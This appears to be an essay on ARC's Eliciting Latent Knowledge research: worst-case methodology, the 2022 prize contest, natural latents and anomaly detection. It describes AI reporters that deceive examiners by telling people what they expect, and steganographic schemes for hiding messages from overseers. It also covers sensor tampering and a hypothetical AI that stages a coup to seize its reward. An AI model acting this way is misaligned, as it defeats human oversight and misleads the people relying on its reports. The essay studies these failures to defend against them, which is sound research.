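Christiano and colleagues expected interpretability researchers to check whether their interpretations of different parts of a network fit together, and to judge which interpretation was less likely to involve inventing the concept from scratch. These judgements amount to regularisers, like the penalties ARC had already tried, so ARC saw interpreting a network and training a reporter as closely related. A complete set of criteria could serve either as a loss function for training or as a recipe for automated interpretability.

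The same issue came up after ARC announced the results of its prize. A reader asked whether people could train many reporters and then pick out the honest one by hand. Christiano answered that ARC would "basically declare victory" if a person could look at two reporters, one of them the direct translator, and tell which it was. But unless the person thought of something clever, they would have to use one of the existing proposals to tell them apart, and all of those had counterexamples.

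Another participant pointed out that a precise enough description of how to tell the reporters apart could also be used as a penalty in training, so choosing between them after training is not a fundamentally different approach. It may still have a practical advantage, because feedback during training can reward a reporter for deceiving its examiners, while a test applied only after training does not.

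The reader had suggested giving many reporters unfamiliar inputs and looking for outliers, reasoning that training would produce translators less often than simulators. The reply was that there are exponentially many ways to modify a human simulator to behave differently on unfamiliar inputs. Each variant could be more likely than the translator, so an outlier might easily be another simulator.

De Blanc's method of matching models that can simulate each other shows that a fully explicit criterion can still lead to the wrong translation. Suppose the world is in state X, where somebody has tampered with the sensors to make it look to people like state Y. The method allows X to be mapped to Y, because this exactly reproduces how people expect the world to behave, but the correct translation of X is "a situation in which the sensors look like Y". ARC doubted that this would surprise de Blanc,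 who had not claimed a solution for the worst case.

ARC's demand that the criteria be complete may be the weakest step in its argument. People often recognise things correctly without being able to say how. The critic who used logic therefore proposed training a reporter on the judgements of interpretability experts, who would interpret both small and large pieces of the predictor. The experts would also follow the predictor through its training and note when each concept first appeared. The critic compared this to the name "Neptune", which refers to its planet partly because astronomers gave it that name in 1846 and later speakers passed it on.

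The critic accepted that interpretability would have to improve a lot before this was feasible, and that the reporter would copy any systematic mistakes the experts made. The experts might also do well on the networks they had studied but badly on the next one. Under ARC's rules, that possibility is enough to reject the method. A developer who has only one network to deal with, and good evidence that the experts understand it, could reasonably be less strict.

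### Declining the assumption without denying it

None of this requires real networks to be hard to read. Christiano and colleagues found it plausible that AI will think in familiar concepts. They also named mechanistic interpretability as one way ELK might turn out to be easy in practice, in which case their counterexamples from ontology mismatch would never really come up.

ARC had noticed that people who are optimistic about alignment tend to hold one of two views. Some expect ELK to be easy even for very intelligent systems. Others expect it to become a problem eventually, but think developers can manage for a while with weaker systems, trained on tasks that people can break into pieces they understand, and that those systems could then help find a lasting solution. ARC wanted a worst-case solution so that nobody would have to rely on either view being right.

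Finding a diamond neuron in one network would therefore not refute ARC's argument, but the argument does not make the search pointless. To dismiss the harder test cases, a builder would need a convincing argument that every capable predictor must represent diamonds simply and recognisably. The natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that very different minds tend to learn many of the same concepts, might supply part of that argument, and researchers can use probes to test how far it holds in existing networks.

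### The premises that ARC kept

ARC still made some assumptions about predictors. The table sets them beside those it refused.

| Premise | ARC's position |
|---|---|
| Some feature of the computation tracks the fact and improves the prediction | Kept as a sign that the predictor knows the fact |
| A correct translation into human concepts exists | Kept as an intuition, without proof |
| Bayes nets are a fair test case | Kept, as one case among several |
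| The correct translation is simple | Refused |
| People could recognise the correct translation | Refused unless somebody describes how |

Without the premise about tracking, there might be no latent knowledge to elicit, and a wrong answer could reflect missing knowledge rather than a failure to report it. ARC's informal criteria require more than a correlation between an internal feature and the fact. The fact must affect the loss, so that different outputs would have been best if the fact had been different. On the input in question, the network must also do better than it would have if its stated answer had been right, and the same feature must be responsible for the better performance.

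Suppose, for example, a picture covers the lens, and the predictor correctly forecasts a faint pattern of reflections that people would overlook. That forecast would have been wrong if the camera had been showing the real diamond. If the reporter still answers that the camera shows the real diamond, it is probably failing to report something the predictor knows. ARC left the final decision to human judgement. It did not offer its criteria as a definition of knowledge, and did not expect a formal one until somebody had solved the problem.

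Friedl and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect capable systems to have knowledge of this kind. They use a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt about environments where an agent's decisions affect only its own reward and its best policy depends on how the world works. In almost all such environments, as an agent approaches optimal performance under every change of circumstances, its model of the world approaches the true causal model. But the theorem treats the agent only as a rule that assigns a policy to each change of circumstances, so it doesn't show how a network would store its model.

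Friedl and colleagues also note that philosophers disagree about what belief is. Representationalists identify a belief with an internal representation, while dispositionalists define it by how it shows in behaviour. On the dispositionalist view, a network could believe that the diamond is gone even if no part of it stood for that fact. ARC's criteria are closer to representationalism because they require a feature of the computation, but that feature can take any form.

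ARC had weaker grounds for assuming that a correct translation exists. It relied on the intuition that both models correspond to the same reality. Christiano and colleagues thought a better philosophical account of that correspondence might lead to a solution, but they did not know whether ELK required such an account.

*ELK Thought Dump* explores such an account. In its example, Alice judges Bob's beliefs true when they correspond to her own, so her judgement can be wrong only if her own beliefs are. This leaves "correspond" undefined, and it is especially hard to define when one of the two is a black box. The post compares ELK's predictor to the hypotheses in Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, which count as knowledge only because they predict observations well.

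Christiano and colleagues also sketched a statistical test. Let H be the hypothesis that people and the predictor are reasoning about the same reality and that the reporter matches up the right parts of their models. Suppose the reporter's answers fit together, and let r be the reason they do. Then H is probably true if

P(r | H) / P(r | a random reporter) > 1 / P(H)

where P(H) is the probability of H before anyone has looked at the reason. The hope was that the human simulator would fail this test. It searches for answers that fit together, so the fact that they do is little evidence that it has found the right translation. ARC could not say precisely what a reason was, and its later search for formal explanations took up that question.

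In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, ARC described Bayes nets as "just one test case" and said its training strategies did not depend on them. ARC also considered predictors that make deductions from premises generated by a neural network. An earlier version of the ELK report had covered more kinds of reasoning, including deduction in propositional logic, but as far as ARC could tell, none of them made a difference. ARC thought its arguments applied directly to richer probabilistic models, but was less sure about non-Bayesian models.

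It may be harder to elicit knowledge from a predictor that keeps learning while it makes a prediction. For each input, such a predictor might first work out what kinds of objects are in the vault and then train a new, small model of how they interact. Some of its knowledge may exist only in this inner model, whose variables can mean something different each time. The reporter would then need to solve a small ELK problem for every input. Training might instead produce a reporter that fits an inner human simulator each time, since this would answer the training questions just as well.

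Christiano and colleagues had preliminary ideas for such cases but set them aside until they understood the simpler ones. They did not know whether ontology identification, the problem that Bayes nets illustrate, made up 50 per cent or 5 per cent of the remaining difficulty. Failure on Bayes nets can therefore be a fair reason to reject a method, even though a method that passes might still fail on other predictors.

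### Whether the premises are consistent

The premises ARC kept can be used to argue against its refusal. If the predictor uses a fact to lower its loss, it must already compute something that tracks the fact, so reading the fact off should not take more computation than making the prediction. One of the ELK report's authors later partly agreed, saying that the translator's computation could grow without limit as the predictor grows, but that it was unclear whether it could ever far exceed the predictor's. It might always be 0.1 per cent of the predictor's, for instance. If "knowledge" means only what the predictor uses, there was some hope that the translator needs at most as much computation as the predictor, plus an amount that depends only on the human model.

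This would limit the translator's computation but not the length of its description. In the Game of Life, for instance, the list of cell patterns can be much longer than the rules, yet comparing the grid with that list may take far less computation than simulating the grid. So even if the predictor uses a fact and a correct translation exists, a preference for short descriptions can still select the human simulator. A correct translation can also be too hard for gradient descent to find.

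Even if a translation exists, people might not recognise it. Egyptian hieroglyphs had correct translations before anyone found the Rosetta Stone. A scholar with a wrong but plausible dictionary might still have been unable to discover the mistake.

ARC also used the two groups of premises differently. The premise that some feature tracks the fact limits the breaker, who cannot win by describing a reporter that merely lacks the information. Simplicity and recognisability would help the builder by reducing the number of reporters to rule out. The existence of a translation matters to both, because the breaker needs a correct answer that the reporter failed to give and the builder needs something for training to find. The same author said that ARC would want to refine its statement of the problem if somebody found a predictor for which ELK was impossible, but knew of no such case at the time.

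The premises are therefore consistent, but the ones ARC kept are easiest to check in examples that it designed itself. In the Game of Life example, the glider's cell pattern is clearly the right translation of the human object D because ARC specified both the predictor's model and the human's, whereas a developer has only the trained network. In the messy mismatches that worried ARC most, it might be unclear even to ARC what the predictor knows or which translation is correct, in which case the breaker could not point to an unambiguous failure. ARC planned to solve the cases with a clear right answer before trying the unclear ones.

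## From 2022: was the worst-case standard too demanding?

ARC had found a plausible case in which each method it tried would fail, but it had not shown that every possible method must fail. In early 2022 it invited others to propose methods and paid for the best ones. To turn down an entry, ARC had to describe a case that would defeat it, and some of those cases were much more pessimistic than others. The contest therefore gives some idea of how demanding the standard was in practice.

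### The prize contest

*Prizes for ELK proposals* listed nine properties that seem to make ELK hard and required an entry to work in a situation that had all nine. Several came from the ELK report, such as a predictor that is far larger than the human model but has a shorter description. Others concerned the attack on the vault, which might cut the cameras and actuators off from the world and connect them to a convincing simulation, so that nothing anybody did afterwards would reveal it. An undetectable attack might also have no recognisable similarity to a detectable one, even in its early steps. Entrants could instead argue that some of these properties were impossible or contradicted each other.

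An entry that forced ARC to add something new to the test case won at least $5,000. ARC offered $50,000 for a proposal it had not yet considered that either looked promising enough or could be broken only with a new idea.

*ELK First Round Contest Winners* lists $70,000 in awards to eight people, chosen from 30 proposals by 25 entrants. The largest award, $20,000, went to Sam Marks. By the end of the contest, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had received 197 proposals and awarded a total of $274,000, made up of 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each. Nobody won the $50,000 prize. Most entries explored approaches that ARC had also considered, and ARC admitted that it had underestimated how much they would converge. It warned that it had made many fuzzy judgement calls, and that an entry without a prize might still contain a good idea.

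More than half of the prizewinning entries that ARC listed proposed training the reporter to be useful to another AI. The second AI uses the reporter's answers for some task, most often guessing the predictor's activations, and training rewards the reporter when the second AI does well. A human simulator should be a poor helper, because its answers contain only what a person would conclude from the video.

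ARC's first reply was that the reporter could use steganography, hiding messages to the second AI inside innocent-looking answers. If a reporter can phrase an answer in 16 ways without changing its meaning, its choice of phrasing can carry log₂ 16 = 4 bits of information. It can also make up answers to questions on which people have no firm view. If the honest answer to such questions is "yes" 90 per cent of the time, an honest answer carries about 0.47 bits on average. An answer chosen purely as a code can carry a full bit, which makes the dishonest reporter more useful to the second AI.

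Some entrants blocked simple steganography by removing the original phrasing and requiring the answers to be consistent with each other. To defeat these entries, ARC needed a more elaborate reporter, which chooses a complete, consistent story about the world and encodes its message in that choice. The reporter could vary facts that nothing else depends on, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. If the rules exclude irrelevant questions, it could vary the details of a suspected break-in, since the video leaves many of them open. ARC was not sure that a reporter could always do this efficiently. It called this a substantive extra pessimistic assumption and gave prizes to the entries that could be defeated only by making it. Entries that simple steganography could defeat received only honourable mentions, because ARC thought such hidden channels were essentially always available.

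Two other families of proposals tried to withhold what the simulator needs, or to make it reveal itself:

- **Compression.** A separate network shrinks the predictor's state to a short code that is enough to answer many questions but not to reconstruct the video. ARC answered that the separate network could do the simulating. It would work out which worlds a person would consider possible and store a code for one of them. That code can be shorter than an honest one, because it leaves out everything that means nothing to people. The obvious way to compute it involves listing every possible world, so ARC did not know whether the counterexample was feasible.
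- **Interventions.** Abram Demski's entry asks what would follow if some answer had been different. Developers make the smallest change to the predictor's state that flips the answer, rerun the later computation, and let people judge whether the other answers still make sense. ARC imagined a reporter that watches one fixed spot in the predictor. While the spot looks normal, the reporter simulates a person watching the video. If somebody has altered the spot, it reads the alteration as a coded description of the hypothetical and simulates a person thinking about that. Altering the spot takes a smaller change than altering the diamond, so the procedure selects it.

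Another proposal had the predictor outsource some of its work to an AI that reasons in human terms. If the predictor described the vault honestly, this helper could do some of the predictor's computation. ARC pointed out that the helper could do more if the predictor instead described a fictional room containing a computer running whatever calculation the predictor needed. The helper would carry out that calculation to predict what happens next in the room, and its picture of the world would have almost nothing to do with the vault.

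ARC could defeat every entry it described, but some of its objections were more convincing than others. The objection to simple steganography holds for almost any system that answers in language. The objection to compression might require an impossible amount of computation. Under ARC's rules, both methods count as failures until somebody shows otherwise, but a developer choosing between them would want to know which objection was more realistic.

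### The forecasts

Christiano had put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50 per cent, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25 per cent. The contest tells us little about the first number. Suppose a contest of a few weeks had a 10 per cent chance of finding a solution if there was one. The chance that a solution exists, given that nobody found it, is then

0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5) ≈ 47%

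Even if the contest had had a 50 per cent chance of finding it, the probability would fall only to 33 per cent. The second forecast is easier to compare with events. Christiano and colleagues had been optimistic that by the end of 2022 they would either make significant progress towards a solution or have a clear sense of why the problem is hard. The contest produced new tricks and new counterexamples, but it did not produce a strategy that survived the counterexamples or a proof that no strategy could.

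The first forecast also matters for the dispute about the standard, because Christiano himself estimated a 50% chance that researchers were looking for something that does not exist. He argued that the search was still worthwhile because researchers would learn from its failures.

### Whether an unlikely failure should count

The simplest objection to the worst-case standard is that it ignores how often a method fails. Suppose one training method would produce an honest reporter in 99 per cent of the networks that developers might plausibly build, and another in half of them. The standard rejects both and gives no reason to prefer the first. This objection is especially relevant to readable representations, because even if most networks stored facts in a form that people can find, ARC's standard would still treat a method that relied on this as a failure.

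In the discussion under Christiano's post on methodology, a commenter tried to locate the standard on a scale of five attitudes to an alignment scheme:

1. Naive: people accept the scheme once they can tell a story about how it works.
2. Typical-case: they look hard for failures, and accept the scheme if failure does not seem the most likely outcome.
3. Worst-case: they accept it only if they cannot think of a plausible failure.
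4. Ordinary paranoia: they accept it only if they cannot think of a logically and physically possible failure.
5. Security mindset: they also want an argument that the scheme will work, from concrete premises that each seem very likely to be true.

The commenter put Christiano at the third level and asked what "plausible" meant, since a loose reading would turn that level into the fourth and a strict one into the second. Christiano replied that he saw a spectrum and did not need a firm line. He wanted the most plausible remaining failure to become less and less plausible, until it was obviously not worth worrying about. He regarded the fifth level as a later stopping point and expected experiments to replace much of the theory by then.

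The ELK report falls between the third and fourth levels. It accepts a predictor built on a Bayes net as a test case, however unlikely one may be, but dismisses the reporter that answers "banana" in 2022, even though such a reporter is also possible.

Rohin Shah found that this left a lot to personal judgement. He could defeat any algorithm with one generic story, in which the network learns a rule of thumb that works in every situation the developers considered and fails disastrously in one they did not. The story seemed to meet Christiano's standard, but accepting it would make the search for an algorithm pointless. Christiano answered that he would start from such a story and ask what the rule of thumb was and why it failed so badly. He would keep asking for detail, but only a limited number of times, because nobody can specify a billion parameters one by one. Shah thought this reasonable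 but did not think he could reproduce Christiano's judgements, so two people applying the same standard could reject different methods.

Another commenter thought the field was too reluctant to add assumptions. This commenter had designed an AI agent with three safety interlocks, which limit the agent's capabilities in specific ways to make it easier for people to control. One can always invent a very unlikely story in which the interlocks fail. The commenter proposed reducing that risk to a low level, supporting the estimate with simulations and real trials, and then assuming that the failure will not happen. Christiano's method allows explicit assumptions, so the disagreement is over how much evidence one needs before making them. For a claim about representations, the equivalent evidence would be a measured failure rate and a reason to expect the same rate in the next network.

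Buck Shlegeris, an alignment researcher who had commented on the ELK report, argued in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021) that people confuse several different reasons for assuming the worst. An opponent may be searching for weaknesses, so even a rare one matters. Or most of the available options may be bad, so a bad one will probably be chosen even if nobody is aiming for it. Researchers may also make pessimistic assumptions for convenience, because a solution that works under them will also work in easier conditions.

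All of these reasons can apply to the vault. Its search procedure can find even rare plans that fool the reporter. If the reporter misses only one plan in a million and the search considers a billion, it will miss about a thousand. But it does not follow that developers will end up with a rare kind of network, since gradient descent has no particular tendency to choose the predictor that is hardest to read. For unusual predictors, ARC has to rely on the argument from convenience, or on its concern that later networks will differ from the ones people have studied. A researcher could reasonably demand a reporter that no plan can fool while accepting good evidence about how networks of a given type store their knowledge.

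The argument from convenience depends on how the search works. One commenter under the methodology post recognised it as a technique from programming research, where people solve problems of the form

there is an x such that, for every y, P(x, y)

Here x is an alignment proposal, y is a plausible world, and P(x, y) means that the proposal is safe in that world. Checking every world at once is too hard, so researchers keep a short list of worlds that have caused trouble, find a proposal that works in all of them, and look for a new world, even an unlikely one, in which it fails. They add that world to the list and repeat. The ELK contest followed this procedure, with nine properties as its starting list.

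Another reader doubted that speed would help much, because a proposal eventually has to work in every plausible world, including realistic ones that toy examples leave out. Christiano agreed that this would become an issue once a proposal had passed all the toy cases, but he thought the field was a long way from that point.

Demski, who had won a prize in the contest, defended the method on different grounds in *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* (2022). He described the builder and breaker as cooperating to find a plan with few assumptions, each stated clearly and as plausible as possible. The builder keeps good ideas from being dismissed too early, and the breaker keeps bad ones from being accepted. On this account, even an unlikely counterexample is useful, because it exposes an assumption the builder hadn't noticed making. For example, a builder who had taken for granted that the predictor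 has a neuron for the diamond would have to state and defend that assumption.

### ARC's advice for practice

ARC advised developers to combine methods that had counterexamples in a varied group of reporters and to heed even a single alarm. The objection would be much stronger if ARC had told them to ignore every such method. For some reporters, Christiano and colleagues would have combined the penalties on size, computation time and working with other predictors, adjusting the balance between size and time. They would have asked highly skilled people to devise consistency checks and difficult questions case by case, since they had no general method for devising either.

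For example, if ten reporters each detect 30 per cent of hidden tampering, and their successes are independent, the chance that at least one detects a given case is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97 per cent. If each also raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of safe plans, the group will wrongly reject nearly 10 per cent of them. But if all ten are human simulators that have learned from similar people, they will miss the same cases, and ten may detect no more than one would. The benefit depends on at least one reporter failing differently from the rest.

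Some contest entries had proposed the opposite rule, keeping only reporters that agree with the majority. The Alignment Research Center replied that this cannot help unless the group already includes direct translators. If training favours a particular human simulator, the majority rule will tend to favour it too. Under the rule that a single alarm is enough, even an outnumbered honest reporter could catch the tampering.

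Christiano and colleagues thought such a combination might plausibly work for ontology identification and other straightforward cases, so they rejected these methods as solutions but recommended them as precautions. The two positions are consistent, and they answer the complaint that unlikely failures rule out useful methods. But they leave open how much a developer should trust the combination, because the builder-breaker game identifies possible failures without estimating how often they occur.

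### Whether capable learners share human concepts

Another objection is that the worst cases are implausible. The world itself may lead every capable learner to roughly the same concepts, in which case no predictor would know about vaults but have nothing corresponding to "diamond". Wentworth set out this view in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). The hypothesis has three parts. First, only a small summary of a system's details matters far away from it. For example, a gas contains an enormous number of molecules, but someone predicting how it will push on a distant piston mostly needs its temperature, volume and amount. Second, these summaries are the concepts that people ordinarily use. Third, a wide variety of learners will come to use approximately the same ones.

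If all of this held for a given network, the breaker would lose an important move. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves a theorem about part of this. For two agents that have different models of the same environment but make the same predictions about what they can observe, it gives conditions under which one agent's latent variables, which it infers rather than observes, must be a function of the other's.

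The simplest case divides the observations into two parts, X₁ and X₂. Let M be a latent variable in the AI's model and R one in the human's. The theorem needs two conditions:

- Mediation: once M is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂.
- Redundancy: X₁ alone determines R, and so does X₂ alone.

It follows that M determines R. If it didn't, someone who knew M could still learn R from X₁. But R also depends on X₂, so they would learn something new about X₂ from X₁, which mediation rules out.

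A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. If a coin is biased to land heads either 30 or 70 per cent of the time, and somebody flips it 2,000 times, either the first or the second thousand flips are enough to tell which bias it has. Once the bias is known, neither half gives any more information about the other. Any model with a variable that accounts for the connection between the two halves must therefore contain information about the bias. Wentworth and Lorell also prove that, without further constraints, no more general conditions would guarantee a translation.

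Their theorems allow for small errors. For the case above, the ordinary rules of information theory give

H(R | M) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | M) + H(R | X₁) + H(R | X₂)

H(R | M) is the average uncertainty about R, in bits, once M is known. I(X₁; X₂ | M) is the information the two sets of observations still give about each other once M is known. If both conditions nearly hold, the right-hand side is small, and M nearly determines R.

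ARC had assumed on intuition that a correct translation exists. The theorem proves that one does whenever its conditions hold, but several gaps remain between the mathematics and the SmartVault.

The theorem requires the two agents to agree in their predictions. ELK is hard because the predictor forecasts events that people cannot, such as the effects of an attack that relies on unfamiliar physics. Applying the theorem only to observations that people and the predictor forecast equally well would probably exclude the attacks that matter.

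Redundancy also fails in the case that ARC cared about. Let X₁ be the camera's video and X₂ the reading of a scale under the pedestal. Normally either is enough to tell whether the diamond is there, but neither is if a thief fools both sensors. Both still determine whether the vault looks as if it contains a diamond, which is close to what the human simulator reports. The theorem's error terms are averages, so a rare deception hardly affects them. If appearances are wrong in one situation in a thousand, knowing how the vault looks leaves at most about 0.011 bits of uncertainty, on average, about whether the diamond is there, so a theorem that holds to within 0.02 bits cannot distinguish the diamond's presence from its appearance.

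Developers might avoid this by choosing X₁ and X₂ to be parts of the vault, such as two halves of the diamond, instead of sensor readings. They would then have to show that the person's concepts and the predictor's representations refer to the same parts, which is part of the translation they wanted.

Finally, "M determines R" means only that some function maps M to R. That function could be longer than the predictor, as the list of cell patterns may be in ARC's Game of Life example. The theorem does not identify which activations in a trained network make up M, or establish whether people would recognise the right function. To use the result, researchers would have to find a mediating variable in a real network, check that the human concept stays redundant under tampering, and show that the function from the variable to the concept is short enough to learn. Until then, natural latents support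 the view that a translation often exists, but not that people can read it.

Developers could also try to force the AI's ontology to be compatible with the human one, as a contestant suggested in the discussion under *Prizes for ELK proposals*. ARC thought its existing counterexamples broadly covered this. The likely difficulty is that restricting the predictor to human concepts might remove the concepts that make it effective. That could be a far greater handicap than doubling the computation used to train the reporter. On one rough estimate from the discussions around the report, training a reporter might take 10 per cent as much computation as training the predictor, so doubling it would raise the figure only to 20 per cent.

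MIRI was more willing to accept that trade-off. Its visible thoughts project aimed to develop AI whose thinking resembles human thinking, which would make problems like ELK easier. According to a comment under ARC's announcement, MIRI was quite sceptical that a worst-case solution to ELK was possible. That would be a reason to train AI to have readable representations, since they might not be readable otherwise.

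### Whether ELK missed the harder problems

Some MIRI researchers made the opposite criticism of ARC, that alignment was harder than its approach implied. Christiano had described egregious misalignment as an extreme and somewhat strange failure that should be avoidable. Yudkowsky called this a bizarre way to describe the default result of optimising for almost anything. He worried that newcomers would think such a failure required some unusual extra code.

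A commenter replied that most possible bridge designs would fall down, yet one could reliably make money by betting that newly built bridges will stand. Yudkowsky responded that this relies on somebody being able to sketch a bridge that would not fall, and that nobody could yet do the equivalent for AI. Christiano preferred his comparison with software. He added that if asked for a bridge that stands even in the worst case, he would ask why that should be possible. His confidence in a worst-case solution therefore depended partly on whether alignment is more like programming or building bridges, and he did not claim to have settled that.

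Nate Soares, also of MIRI, reviewed several research plans in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), including one based on ELK. His main concern was that an AI's abilities might suddenly extend to many new areas while its good behaviour did not. He argued that most plans either did not address this or assumed it would not happen. If he is right, even a good reporter for today's network may not help for long, because the network's internal reasoning could change just as it becomes dangerous.

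Christiano and colleagues had acknowledged that ELK was a narrow slice of alignment. They were not trying to work out what people value, analyse the incentives of powerful optimisers, or define agency. But they thought ELK might contain much of the difficulty, and illustrated this with an imaginary AI called Cakey. Cakey learns to bake cakes and receives a score for how delicious each one is. Once it is clever enough, it stages a coup and forces everyone to give its cakes the top score forever. ARC's hoped-for alternative has four steps:

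1. Search for instructions that would let people with AI assistance bake cakes as good as Cakey's.
2. The best instructions may rely on an opaque model of the world, so use ELK to connect that model to things people care about, such as whether anyone is alive.
3. Have people use those connections to score possible futures.
4. Train a new AI on the scores.

ARC believed much of the difficulty was in step 2. It admitted that the new AI might behave well in training and then seek power once deployed. ARC hoped a solution to ELK would help with this too, because both problems require a way to favour an honest system over a dishonest one that performs equally well in training.

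The hope is weakest where the network searches and plans. A predictor might, for example, have a scratchpad for intermediate results, use an inner model to decide what to write there, and store knowledge both in that model and in the procedures it runs on the scratchpad. Developers would then face at least two smaller ELK problems. Christiano and colleagues said they had very little idea how hard this would be, and they expected that their own practical advice would almost certainly fail for large enough networks of this kind. So ARC and its critics agreed that ontology identification might not be the hardest part.

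If Soares and Yudkowsky are right, the worst-case standard was reasonable and ARC applied it to too small a problem. Their view does not support assuming readable representations, because evidence about a network's present representations is least reliable when its concepts can change abruptly.

### What cryptographers ask of an assumption

A demand for worst-case security still allows some assumptions. Cryptographers protect messages against an opponent who may try anything, yet most of their proofs rest on claims that nobody has proved. A typical proof shows that anybody who could break a system could also solve some mathematical problem, such as finding the prime factors of a very large number. Researchers then try for years to solve the problem efficiently. If they fail, confidence in the system grows, and everybody knows that an efficient solution would undermine that confidence.

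Christiano had used cryptography as a precedent for his own method. He suggested that the work done early in the history of modern cryptography could have been described as telling stories about how somebody might learn a secret. These stories led only gradually to exact definitions such as semantic security. An encryption system is semantically secure if seeing an encrypted message doesn't help an eavesdropper work out anything useful about its content.

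A commenter under the methodology post asked why the analogy between alignment and security did not make Christiano more pessimistic, given how often systems with security proofs turn out to have holes. Christiano was unsure, and said that concrete cases of subtle, surprising errors might change his mind. His impression was that theorists can usually describe an attack that a given proof doesn't cover, and that practical systems fail mostly because people give security little priority. He also doubted that the two fields were so alike, because in alignment the main task is to avoid creating an opponent in the first place.

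The commenter also asked whether Christiano would want "alignment proofs" before anybody relied on an algorithm. He wanted proofs of whatever could be proved and demonstrations of how the system would fail if a key claim were wrong. He would test the claims one by one, change the training in the most harmful ways the safety argument still allowed, and measure how the results varied with scale.

An assumption that is stated exactly and has held up for years can still be false. The Exponential Time Hypothesis says that the logic problem 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(δn) steps for some fixed δ > 0. Many results in complexity theory relied on it until October 2026, when OpenAI's AI refuted it with a machine-checked proof, as Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Researchers had stated the hypothesis as an assumption in those results, so they could tell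 which ones had lost that support.

The claim that neural networks represent concepts in a readable way is too vague to refute. If a probe does not find the diamond, a defender can always say that a better probe would have. A refutable version, with invented figures, might be that every predictor a given procedure trains to a given loss contains a weighted sum of at most 10,000 activations that is positive when the diamond is in the room and negative when it is not. The sum could be wrong in at most one in a million situations, including those in which every sensor misleads. Somebody would also have to prove that a particular training method finds this sum whenever it exists, rather than the sum that tracks whether a person would think the diamond is there.

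Such a claim is harder to test than an assumption about factoring, because anyone can check a proposed factorisation by multiplying the factors. To refute the claim about diamonds, a critic needs a case where the predictor knows the truth, the weighted sum gets it wrong, and the critic can show both. Researchers can create such cases in artificial settings where they control the facts, but those settings may differ from the ones where people need the answer.

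Factoring also remains the same problem over time, so old failures to solve it are still relevant, but each new generation of networks may store its knowledge differently. Ten years of failed attempts to refute a representation hypothesis on small networks would be weak evidence about a much larger one unless somebody could explain why the hypothesis should still hold at that size. The hypothesis would deserve about as much trust as a cryptographic assumption if it came with such an explanation and kept passing tests designed to refute it on new networks.

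## From late 2022: ARC's search for formal explanations

Christiano and colleagues had hoped to judge a reporter by why its answers were consistent with each other. By late 2022, ARC was working almost entirely on defining this kind of explanation. It wanted formal explanations of a network's behaviour that a computer could use even if no person could read them. These explanations would have to cover whatever a network does, so ARC still declined to assume that a network's activations represent concepts in a simple way.

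### The normal reason for a safe diamond

*Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), Christiano's account of joint work with Mark Xu, applies this idea to the vault. Developers first collect trusted cases, in which the diamond appears safe on camera because it really is safe. In the predictor's forecasts for these cases, millions of pixels form a diamond, cameras at different angles agree, and the image stays the same from one frame to the next. The developers then look for an explanation of why the predictor's weights, run on these inputs, produce this very specific pattern. When the predictor forecasts a safe diamond for a new plan, they check whether the same explanation accounts for that forecast, and they reject the plan if it doesn't.

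Suppose the predictor simulates atoms and light. The image is normally stable because the cameras pick up light from an arrangement of atoms that hardly changes. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the image is still stable, but only because the robber copied the diamond's appearance, so the normal explanation fails. It fails even if the fake matches the diamond atom for atom. A diamond's atoms normally stay in place because small disturbances can't dislodge them, whereas here a large disturbance happened to end in the same arrangement.

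To run this check, developers need only the trusted cases and a pattern in the predicted video. They don't have to find a variable for the diamond or know how the predictor represents it. If another predictor treats the diamond as a basic object with stable properties, the explanation will involve that object instead of atoms, but the test is the same. The method detects inputs that the network processes in an unusual way, whereas ordinary anomaly detection looks for inputs that are themselves unusual.

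A diamond can appear safe for many reasons, and even carefully collected trusted data may include a little tampering. Christiano therefore proposed choosing a small number ε, larger than the share of the data that might involve tampering. Developers would consider every set of reasons that accounts for at least 1 − ε of the pattern in the trusted cases. They would reject a new plan if any of these sets failed to account for its forecast.

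For example, suppose nobody tries to steal the diamond in 97 per cent of the trusted cases, the vault locks a thief out in 2.99 per cent, and somebody tampers with the camera in 0.01 per cent. With ε at 0.1 per cent, a selection can leave out tampering but must include the other two reasons. The developers will reject plans that rely on tampering and accept plans that lock thieves out. But they will also reject an effective new defence that never occurred in the trusted cases, even though the vault's AI is there to find such defences.

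Christiano's tentative remedy uses a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. A real defence affects both sensors by keeping the diamond in place, whereas tampering has to affect each sensor separately. Developers would try to select reasons that explain each reading in the new case but explain as little as possible of the agreement between them. If the defence is real, any explanation of the readings includes the diamond's presence, which also explains why they agree, but if there was tampering, the selected reasons can include its effect on each sensor and leave the agreement unexplained. Whether this works depends on what counts as an explanation, so ARC set the remedy aside until it had a better answer to that question.

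### Estimates that later arguments can overturn

A mathematical proof would be a very clear kind of explanation, but Christiano did not expect anybody to prove that a complicated physical simulation keeps diamonds in place. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, looked for something weaker. They started from a habit of estimation that mathematicians use all the time. If nothing is known about how two quantities X and Y are related, one assumes that

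E[XY] = E[X] × E[Y]

where E is the average value. This is the presumption of independence.

Twin primes, which are primes that differ by two, are a good example. Near one million, about one number in 13.8 is prime, so the presumption of independence gives a chance of 1/13.8 × 1/13.8, or about 0.52 per cent, that n and n + 2 are both prime. But n and n + 2 are either both odd or both even, and accounting for this doubles the estimate to 1.05 per cent. Accounting for divisibility by 3 lowers it to 0.79 per cent, and doing the same for all larger primes brings it to about 0.69 per cent, which is close to the real frequency.

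Each step here is a heuristic argument. It changes the best estimate without proving anything, and a later argument can change it again. A heuristic estimator is an algorithm that estimates a given mathematical quantity from a set of such arguments. For a neural network, it might start by treating the activations in a layer as independent, then correct for the correlations described in an explanation. Christiano thought causal scrubbing, a method from the alignment organisation Redwood Research, might provide another usable notion of explanation.

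### Gliders and prime numbers

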